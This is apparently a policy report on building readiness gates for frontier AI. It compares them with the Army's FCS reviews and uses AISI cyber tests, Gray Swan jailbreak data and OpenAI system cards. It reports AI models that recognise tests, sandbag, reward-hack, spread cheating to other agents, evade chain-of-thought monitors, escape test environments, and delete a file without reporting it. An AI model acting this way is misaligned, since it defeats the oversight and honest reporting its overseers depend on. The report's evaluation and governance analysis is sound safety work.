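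Nine months after giving up its promise to act alone, Anthropic held back its models without waiting for a law. This weakens the argument that a company facing competition cannot risk stopping. But the company can end a voluntary pause as freely as it began one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back," and proposes principles for legislation.

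Astra's case ended differently. OpenAI found that the model had reached Critical, the highest threshold for cyberattacks, added safeguards, and has since released Astra models to the public. The rating changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it, which is how the *Preparedness Framework* is supposed to work.

Companies can also limit a release to certain users. OpenAI offers stronger abilities to vetted cybersecurity defenders through a program called Daybreak, and to approved life scientists through one called Rosalind. A military program in the same position would have received conditional approval. Developers can enforce such conditions more easily when a model runs on their own computers, because they can monitor its use and withdraw access.

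### Which outside checks can stop a release?

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission can fine them. If necessary, the Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on sale. The Act does not require developers to get a license before they release a model.

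Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send regulators a report on each covered model. The standard is binding in one sense, but the company still makes the first judgment about whether the risks are acceptable. OpenAI has given responsibility for compliance to its Irish subsidiary, whose board oversees these risks for the EU.

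California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. California cannot refuse permission for a release, but it can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to follow its own published framework. OpenAI has designated its governance document as that framework, so its rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk now has some legal force in the state.

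The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it is much easier to show that a developer broke an exact published threshold than a promise to use holistic judgment. Companies can change their frameworks, too. OpenAI will publish material changes to its governance document, and the reasons for them, within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separate from the documents it prepares for laws such as California's.

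New York's legislature came closer to creating a real gate in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. The bill would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that moved it toward California's approach of requiring disclosure.

Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can find dangers that a developer missed, but they generally test models by agreement with the companies and cannot veto a release. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. The US federal government has shown little interest in slowing developers down. After the September pause, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes," because it was ahead of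 China and intended to stay ahead.

OpenAI has since asked its competitors to accept common limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December 1, developers would have to show at each new threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed an exact threshold or said what a developer would have to show to pass.

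## Where does the comparison with a weapon program fail?

The most basic difference is that a high rating counted in FCS's favor but can be a warning about a frontier model. Models also differ from weapons in their purpose, pace and funding, and in whether anyone can recall them after a mistake. Some of these differences are smaller than they look, and AI companies have repeated several of the habits that weakened the Army's reviews.

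### A model can be dangerous because it works

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is AISI's hardest hacking test so far. AISI published the results on December 1 as *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
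| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had built weak points into its earlier networks for models to find. It put none into Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started on one computer with a connection to the network but no login. It had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password from the research part of a fictional company. AISI gave the models only this goal. They ran experiments, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools.

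The test was easier than a real break-in in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automated software guarded the computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not run well on simulated machines, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders, although these cost more to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

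GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the Zero Energy network, which implies with 95 percent confidence that it would succeed there at least 78 percent of the time. These runs don't show how often it would succeed against a real company, which would have staff, cloud services and old equipment that Zero Energy left out. The comparison between models is better supported, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and failed every time.

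Easy test conditions made FCS technologies look readier than they were, which encouraged officials to go ahead, whereas an easy hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which encourages caution. At a gate for dangerous abilities, the worse mistake is to underestimate a model because of avoidable limits in the test, such as poor tools or a small budget. AISI thought better tools, more money or a human guide could all have improved the models' results.

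Officials could keep the logic of the TRL by rating the safeguards instead of the model, so that a high score is good news again. OpenAI tested Astra with requests for forbidden hacking help that were written to get around its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but 8.5 percent of the requests still succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Assessors would still have to rate the safeguards together against a persistent attacker, much as the Army had to ask how many incoming rounds its active protection system could stop.

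### A general model has no list of requirements

RAND could show that the FCS battery was too small because the Army had specified how long it should last. Nobody writes such requirements for a general model, and some of its abilities emerge unplanned. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI believes that skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. A developer therefore cannot avoid the danger just by leaving hacking out of its goals.

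FCS was less well defined than this contrast suggests. GAO found that the Army began development in May 2003 without having fully defined the individual systems, what they would do or how they would interact. The Army was still settling many of the requirements years later, although weapon programs are supposed to have firm ones.

A gate for a general model can also work without a complete list of uses if it has a list of harms. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks describes a harm in words, and Zero Energy turns a similar harm into a pass-or-fail test. Assessors can run that test without knowing whether customers want the model for legal work or poetry, but they will still miss any harm that isn't on the list.

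Different tests of the same harm can also produce different results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in the company's own tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Yet it broke into Zero Energy on every run that finished. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so even the order of difficulty is uncertain. A single level for "hacking ability" would hide most of these differences.

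### Three new models in six months

FCS spent six years in full development, and GAO reported on it once a year. AI developers move much faster. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by May 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An annual report would have covered all four at once, after newer models had overtaken most of them.

Dangerous abilities also grow quickly. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete could grow 2.4 times during a six-month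 review.

A model can change without a new release. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 and completed a second network that no model had solved before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but a rating of the April version would already have been out of date.

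AI tests can also become too easy as models improve, a problem Army testers did not have, since a mock building remains a fair test for a small robot year after year. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cyber test, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time they tried. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

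Still, a gate could delay a model for less time than it would have delayed FCS. The Army would have had to wait for its engineers to develop the technology, whereas a finished model is ready to test. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. Building a hard enough test takes longer, but testers can start before the model exists. GPT-6 Astra could not solve Irregular's elite challenges in September, which suggests that testers can stay ahead of the models for at least a while.

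### Who can stop the work?

Congress and the Pentagon paid for FCS, so either could have ended it by refusing more money. AI developers raise their own money and sell to their own customers. They also compete with each other, so a developer that waits may lose business to a competitor. The Army had no rival ready to sell a finished FCS if its own was late.

In August, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that commercial pressure might soon end the delay. OpenAI released Astra models within months, but it added safeguards first, so the release alone does not prove that commercial pressure ended the delay.

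The Pentagon also didn't fully use its financial power, since officials kept paying for FCS for six years. Governments that do not fund AI models can pass laws that let them stop those models, and some such laws already apply before a model is on sale. OpenAI extends its legal risk process to some models that only its staff use, if the risk is that a model could get around human oversight.

Other proposals would go further. In August 2026, American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. A law that covers every company would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting.

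### What can a developer take back?

The Army could withhold a vehicle or collect those it had already issued. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it. People who download the weights can keep copies and remove the safeguards, even if a tester finds a serious danger a month later. The Army could also buy a small first batch and stop if it disappointed, but a developer can't limit a release of weights this way because people can make any number of copies from the first one.

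A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to withdraw than a vehicle, because the developer can cut off every customer without collecting any equipment. The Army already had 81 network kits in production when it learned that they were of little use. But the developer cannot undo harm that users have already done or recover stolen weights.

Models can also cause harm before anyone decides to release them. A failed FCS prototype at Fort Bliss was mainly a problem for the soldiers testing it. The Next Web counted at least three occasions in three weeks last summer when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. Meta disclosed that a model still in development had broken into another organization's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured its network and left the model with internet access. Milestone B is a poor guide to preventing such harm. Firing-range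 safety rules are a closer military equivalent because they apply to every test, whether or not the Army ever buys the weapon.

### A model may recognize the test

Being tested does not change how accurately a gun fires, but an AI model sometimes recognizes that it is in a test and may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses it in connection with the company's fixed tests of known risks.

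More testing will not reveal a model's true failure rate if the model can recognize some of the tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of real tasks, but recognizes half of all tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of about 2.5 percent. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 will make that estimate more precise, but it will still be about half the true rate.

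When a model recognizes that it is being tested, that casts more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones. The Astra models could not have broken into Zero Energy merely by realizing that it was a test. But a model that fails to break in, or refuses to do something forbidden, might act differently outside a test.

An AI model can learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Other machines have misled testers only when people arranged it, as when Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests.

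An AI model may recognize that it is being tested, and the best response so far is to combine several kinds of evidence. Alongside its fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and staff use, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behavior. The TRL scale already requires test conditions that resemble real use. AI assessors have another reason to use such conditions, because the more closely a test resembles ordinary work, the harder it is for the model to recognize.

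### Does a model mature through use?

Some developers and officials argue that a model can mature only if people use it. Laboratory tests cover situations testers imagined, but users encounter others. If developers wait for proof of safety before any release, they may never see the failures they need to fix. On this view, they should release a model to a few people, correct what goes wrong and then widen access.

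*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests.

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's science department (DSIT) and the NCSC, similarly notes that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real flaws. The government held weekly sessions in which staff worked alongside security specialists, using frontier models to search its public code for weaknesses.

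The Army also learned through use. In 2006 it set up a task force of soldiers to try out FCS equipment, and by 2009 Army and Pentagon officials had found the task force useful for spotting faults and suggesting design changes, according to GAO. Soldiers also exposed problems with the infantry drone, which had done well in a developmental test but kept failing when they used it.

The objection is that public release makes the public part of the experiment. Soldiers test equipment under commanders on a closed site, and its faults mostly affect them. But a fault in a public model can hurt people who have never used it, and criminals learn from a release at the same time as the developer.

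Limited use is also bad at finding rare failures. If a model did something seriously harmful once in a million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. After a public release with 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. Gradual release is therefore a good way to find common faults that people can correct. For rare and severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, waiting for an example is unacceptable, so the developer has to rely on tests and safeguards beforehand.

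The British sessions and OpenAI's staff trial let people learn from use without involving the public. They were closer to the Army's task force than to a public launch. But their lessons may not last, because the next version of a model can fail in new ways.

### What does carry over from FCS?

The clearest similarity is that the people who want to go ahead assign the ratings. FCS officials gave the higher rating whenever they disagreed with their reviewers, because a high TRL helped the program. An AI developer is instead tempted to rate a model's dangerous abilities too low. OpenAI resisted that temptation with Astra, which it placed at its highest threshold for cyberattacks, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. But OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped in July.

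On November 16 the company announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for conflicts of interest and disputes. Working on site could give these assessors better evidence than the FCS review teams had, since those teams depended on data from the program. But like those teams, the assessors work at the invitation of the organization they are checking.

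The scales also lack a record of predicting actual harm. GAO had a small and disputed set of results linking TRLs to cost growth, but no comparable results exist for capability thresholds. OpenAI defines Critical partly by what a model can do to many well-protected real systems, while Zero Energy is one simulated network. In July 2026 David Slater, a co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. AISI's tougher test has since narrowed the gap between tests and real environments, but it still lacks active defenders.

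The Army also changed its criteria while the work was under way, redefining technologies, shortening its list and adopting several strategies in six years. In August, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its safety rules and that Astra might have reached the top threshold (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The old rules may well have needed replacing, as some of the Army's definitions did. But when a company changes its rules and its models together, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a later approval reflects better safeguards or an easier standard.

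Finally, decisions can come before the evidence. The Army planned to ask Congress for production money before it had tested the network. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on November 13, OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and AISI published its results on December 1. OpenAI may have seen the results privately before the launch, but customers and lawmakers could not. The company was more careful with its largest planned training run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it put that run on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behavior and the safeguards.

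## What would a readiness gate for frontier AI need in order to work?

A readiness gate for frontier AI would need a check before each wider use of a model, done by someone with the power to refuse. Assessors would separately rate the model's usefulness, the harm it could do and the strength of its safeguards. OpenAI already reviews its models before staff use and again before release, but it writes the standard and makes the decision itself.

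Under such a gate, OpenAI would probably have released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to selected customers first. Instead, it released the model to paying subscribers and outside developers on the same day in November.

### Five stages and three ratings

A check belongs before each stage at which new people or systems are exposed to the model.

| Stage | What the model could newly affect | What assessors would need to see first |
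|---|---|---|
| Research use | The test environment, and anything the model could reach by escaping | The developer's strongest models try to break the isolation and fail |
| Staff use | The company's code, messages and internal systems | Few serious violations on replayed staff tasks, and monitors that catch planted ones |
| Selected customers | Customers whose identity the developer has checked | Outsiders' attacks on the safeguards, and a tested way to cut off access |
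| General release | Everyone, including criminals | Safeguards that hold against persistent attackers |
| Public weights | Everyone, permanently | Little ability to cause severe harm even without safeguards |

The usefulness rating would resemble a TRL. It would record what the model has done reliably for people like its next users, so that decision makers could judge whether there is any reason to take a risk. A high usefulness rating could not make up for a poor safety rating.

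The hazard rating would cover what the model could do, for an attacker or on its own, with good tools and no safeguards. The safeguards rating would cover how well the protections planned for the next stage work. One test rarely supports both ratings. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, supports only the hazard rating, because AISI ran the tests with safeguards off.

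Assessors would rate both the hazard and the safeguards for each kind of harm, and a model would advance only if its safeguards matched the hazard in every one. Averaging the ratings would let strong protection against biological misuse make up for weak isolation, but refusing questions about viruses does not make an escaped model less dangerous. At the last stage, when the weights can be downloaded, assessors would ignore safeguards because anyone with the weights can remove them.

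The stage for selected customers has a precedent in OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6, which began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI told the government who the partners were.

### Rules drawn from the Army's mistakes

Assessors should test a model at the scale of its intended use. The Army's 30-node tests could not show whether a network of 5,000 nodes would work. AI agents can also behave differently in groups than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task in a way that passes an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with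 2 percent of the others. Testing the agents individually would have missed most of this cheating.

A readiness gate should show the developer's rating beside an outside rating, because FCS officials gave the higher rating in every disagreement with their reviewers. The two ratings can also differ widely for AI. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

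AISI tested the same model in simulated hacking exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes the attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block them. Both findings can be true, since a model can behave differently in office programming and in hacking exercises. AISI published its findings 25 days after OpenAI's launch, and a customer who read only one of the two accounts would have been misled.

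Officials should fix the criteria before testing, because the Pentagon's list for the 2009 FCS review measured deliveries although Congress had asked for proof. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a biology test for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model had to plan and carry out several weeks of genetic work in a simulated laboratory without help. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be cause for concern, and anyone who sets that limit after the test will already know whether the model passes.

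Developers should record every criterion they drop and every waiver they receive, because the Army improved its readiness score partly by removing immature technologies from the list. A developer may have a good reason to drop a test, such as models having become too strong for it, but the record should show the model's last score on the test, the reason for dropping it and the name of the person who approved the decision. Waivers should also expire. The change log for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a small example of such record-keeping. Six days after publication, OpenAI noted there that it had clarified which alignment tests it built after training the model.

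Assessors should rate a model again after any significant change. The Army once kept a TRL 6 rating that was based on an abandoned design. OpenAI has accepted part of this rule. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise its safety reports when further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. A gate would require the new rating before the changed model reached users. GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of why this matters, since it was worse than its predecessor at resisting some attempts to get around its restrictions.

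Finally, the decision should belong to someone who can withhold something the developer needs. Boeing could earn most of its fee before FCS had proved much, so the Army had little leverage left. For a commercial model, a regulator could withhold permission to sell it. The regulator could also enforce checks during research by refusing a later release if the developer had skipped one. That threat would not work for a model the company never planned to sell, such as the one that escaped from OpenAI in July. For such models, a regulator would need the power to stop training.

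### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a model does something forbidden with probability *p* each time it runs. The chance of *n* independent runs without the forbidden behavior is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95 percent confidence find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. That value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

**Highest failure rate consistent with the tests ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs**

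| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate that testers can rule out |
|---|---|
| 300 | Above about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Above about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | Above about 1 in 1 million |

If testers see one failure, they cannot ignore it and stop at 30,000 runs. They would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

Running that many long tests is expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so 30,000 runs like it would cost about $5 million. At 15.4 hours each, they would take almost 53 years one after another, although testers can run many at once.

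The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and repeat them. If they run 300 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, their 30,000 runs give only 300 independent results. They can then rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100 scenarios, rather than the 1 in 10,000 they wanted. Real models vary somewhat between repeats, so the rate testers can rule out lies between those two figures. Agents that copy one another, as Vaid's did, reduce the number of independent results further.

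The failure rate can also change when users give the same model different work. A model might fail once in 100,000 ordinary tasks but once in 50 repairs of a live database. If those repairs make up 0.1 percent of the tests, the overall rate is about 3 in 100,000, and the model passes a limit of 1 in 10,000. If customers then discover that the model is good at databases, and the repairs grow to 5 percent of its work, the overall rate rises to about 1 in 1,000.

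OpenAI made a similar point in its change log for GPT-6 Astra, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." It asked readers to weigh the clean results alongside the remaining failures, the model's ability to recognize tests and the limits of monitoring.

Counting failure-free runs is a way to assess accident risk, but it works poorly for attacks because attackers choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure. Skill also matters a great deal. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded, but only 1,179 people ever succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, almost anyone who tried 200 times would have succeeded at least once. Many entrants probably gave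 up early, but the figures also suggest that a minority of skilled attackers account for most of the successes. Assessors should therefore report the best attackers' success rate as well as the average.

### GPT-6.2 Astra at the gate

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, is the company's own account of the model's risks and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes and comments on its main findings. In December, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that provides an outside rating.

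The model is useful. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons. It is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Turner quotes two experts in pandemic science who used a version without safeguards and found it weak at inventing new biological threats. Mowshowitz doubts that the model belongs at Critical for biology, but is not certain, partly because a model might deliberately underperform on a dangerous test.

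The evidence on safeguards is mixed. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognizing tests. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought (its written reasoning). OpenAI's safety overview says GPT-6 Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor, so this is the second decline in a row in how well the models can be monitored. OpenAI also found that resistance to misuse had slipped, and it adjusted the point at which both new models refuse high-risk requests.

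Gray Swan's results are better news for OpenAI:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models Gray Swan tested. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

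*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, in which Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The test also counts tampering with the scorer as cheating.

Astra's 0.8 percent is an average over those 25 scenarios, not the rate at which the model cheats in ordinary use. The ordinary rate could be lower, because Gray Swan chose situations that offer a chance to cheat and much everyday work offers none. It could also be higher, because customers will find situations the scenarios don't cover, and some will run large teams of agents that can learn to cheat from one another.

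A low average can also include a scenario in which the model often cheats. If the model cheated in 20 percent of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, its average would be 0.8 percent. With only 25 scenarios, even a model that never cheated in the test could still cheat in about one in nine scenarios of the same kind.

User reports cannot provide a failure rate. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, but nobody knows how many tasks went well over the same period. A classifier labeled 217 of the complaints as reward hacking, and the people running the site have not verified the events. OpenAI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra came closer to what a gate would need because it used the kind of work OpenAI's staff do. To be useful at a gate, such a simulation would have to produce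 a failure rate for each kind of serious violation as well as a comparison with the previous model.

With this evidence, the five checks might have gone as follows:

| Stage | Likely decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research use | Wait for one more test | OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of its barriers in October, so assessors would want the attacks repeated after the repairs |
| Staff use | Approve with close monitoring | Alignment scores held steady, but the monitors became easier to evade |
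| Selected customers | Approve | Cheating was rare, and OpenAI can identify these customers and cut them off |
| General release | Not yet | Gray Swan measured single attempts and AISI tested without safeguards, so neither result shows how the safeguards hold against a persistent attacker |
| Public weights | Refuse | Anyone could use the hacking abilities that AISI measured |

OpenAI could reasonably dispute the fourth decision. It has run its own tests of attacks on the safeguards, and it can monitor accounts and block those that misuse its models. If outside assessors confirmed its test results against skilled attackers, the decision could change within weeks. The case for waiting rests mainly on the biological figure. At 2.9 percent per attempt, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts. Breaking a safeguard once does not give anyone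 a weapon, but a regulator would want to know how much useful help it provides.

### Would the ratings mean anything?

Some of a gate's numbers would look more precise than they are. With 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent and Sol's 1.1 percent are too close to rank the two models. Skilled testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model, as Irregular and AISI did about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability.

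A gate can work despite this uncertainty if it has a few broad levels and requires written reasons for each rating. Assessors should publish the range of rates that fits the evidence, and officials should not base the decision on a difference smaller than that range. When two competent testers rate a hazard differently, officials should act on the higher rating until someone explains the difference.

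Gaming is harder to deal with, because both the developer and the model may do it. A developer can train a model on material that resembles the tests, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Models also cheat on their own, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have an ability it lacks, which would inflate its usefulness rating. Hazard ratings can be too low if a model hides an ability it has. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers instructed it to.

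Testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot cheating, and both can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a partial remedy, in which testers plant flaws in the tasks and software automatically detects when a model exploits one. This method reveals less about cheats that the testers did not anticipate. When agents share their work, catching one cheat does not always prevent others. In Vaid's experiments, 34 percent of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. Testers should therefore keep failed attempts away from the agents they test next.

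### Would careful developers fall behind?

A gate would take time and money. According to eWeek, OpenAI's extra monitoring raises the barrier to building frontier models, and pauses in training lengthen the wait between releases. If only some developers accept the delay and expense, the others gain customers.

Making the checks as quick as AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra would solve part of the problem. Staged release also reduces the loss, because vetted customers can pay for the model while the remaining tests continue. More hazardous models should require more testing, so that a small company with a weak model faces only a few cheap tests.

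The gate would also need to apply to everyone who sells in a market, wherever the developer is based. No national gate can stop a developer abroad from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. That is a strong reason for agreements between governments, but a weaker reason to abandon the gate, because careful developers can also cause harm, as OpenAI's escapes showed.

A shortage of assessors could delay everyone equally. If 20 models a year needed a full review, and each review took ten specialists four weeks, that would be 800 weeks of work, enough to employ about 17 people full time. That is a small team, but few people understand both frontier models and, say, virus engineering, and AI companies compete to hire them. Reviewing every significant update would multiply the work.

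Automated tests can do most of the assessment work. Gray Swan has already published reports on 78 model releases, far more than expert panels could cover. Officials could reserve the panels for models that score high on hazard. They could also pay assessors from a common fund to which all developers contribute, so that no assessor depends on the goodwill of the company it rates. Some findings would have to stay secret. OpenAI did not publish what its two pandemic experts learned, because the details could help an attacker, but it could still publish their overall verdict.

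### Licensing, safety cases and audits

Existing proposals each supply part of such a gate, and companies' own policies already contain some of the rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that several developers share, including conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, and some form of outside oversight. The companies made these promises themselves and can rewrite them.

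Licensing would put the decision outside the company. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option they considered. New York's original RAISE bill did not require a permit, so the state would have had to act against a company that had already misjudged its model. A license requirement shifts the burden to the developer, which must convince the official before release.

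The weakness of licensing is that the official must be able to judge the evidence. A license based on a checklist would repeat the mistake of the 2009 FCS criteria. A license could also protect large companies from competition if small ones couldn't afford to apply.

A safety case would give the official something better to judge, an explicit argument whose weakest step assessors can attack. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

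- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Outside controls would stop it.
- It can be trusted even though it has dangerous abilities.
- Credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Which of these arguments a developer can use depends on the stage. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its controls, so it can rely on little except the inability argument. OpenAI cannot make that argument about GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills, and the model's growing ability to evade monitors weakens the control argument. That leaves the trust argument, which is the hardest to prove when the model may recognize that it is being tested.

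Outside audits check whether the developer's evidence is accurate. Gray Swan and AISI test models from the outside, while the four organizations embedded at OpenAI can also examine its monitoring and internal practices. An auditor with that access could find a dropped test or a misreported result that outside testers would miss. But an audit stops nothing unless someone is required to act on its findings, and the developer can ask an auditor it invited to leave.

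The three proposals work best together. A developer would submit a safety case, auditors would check it, and a licensing authority could refuse a license. OpenAI's December proposal for common safety checks could move in this direction if governments, not competitors, decided whether a developer had passed. Only licensing needs a new law. Starting with their next model release, developers could publish outside ratings beside their own and list their waivers.
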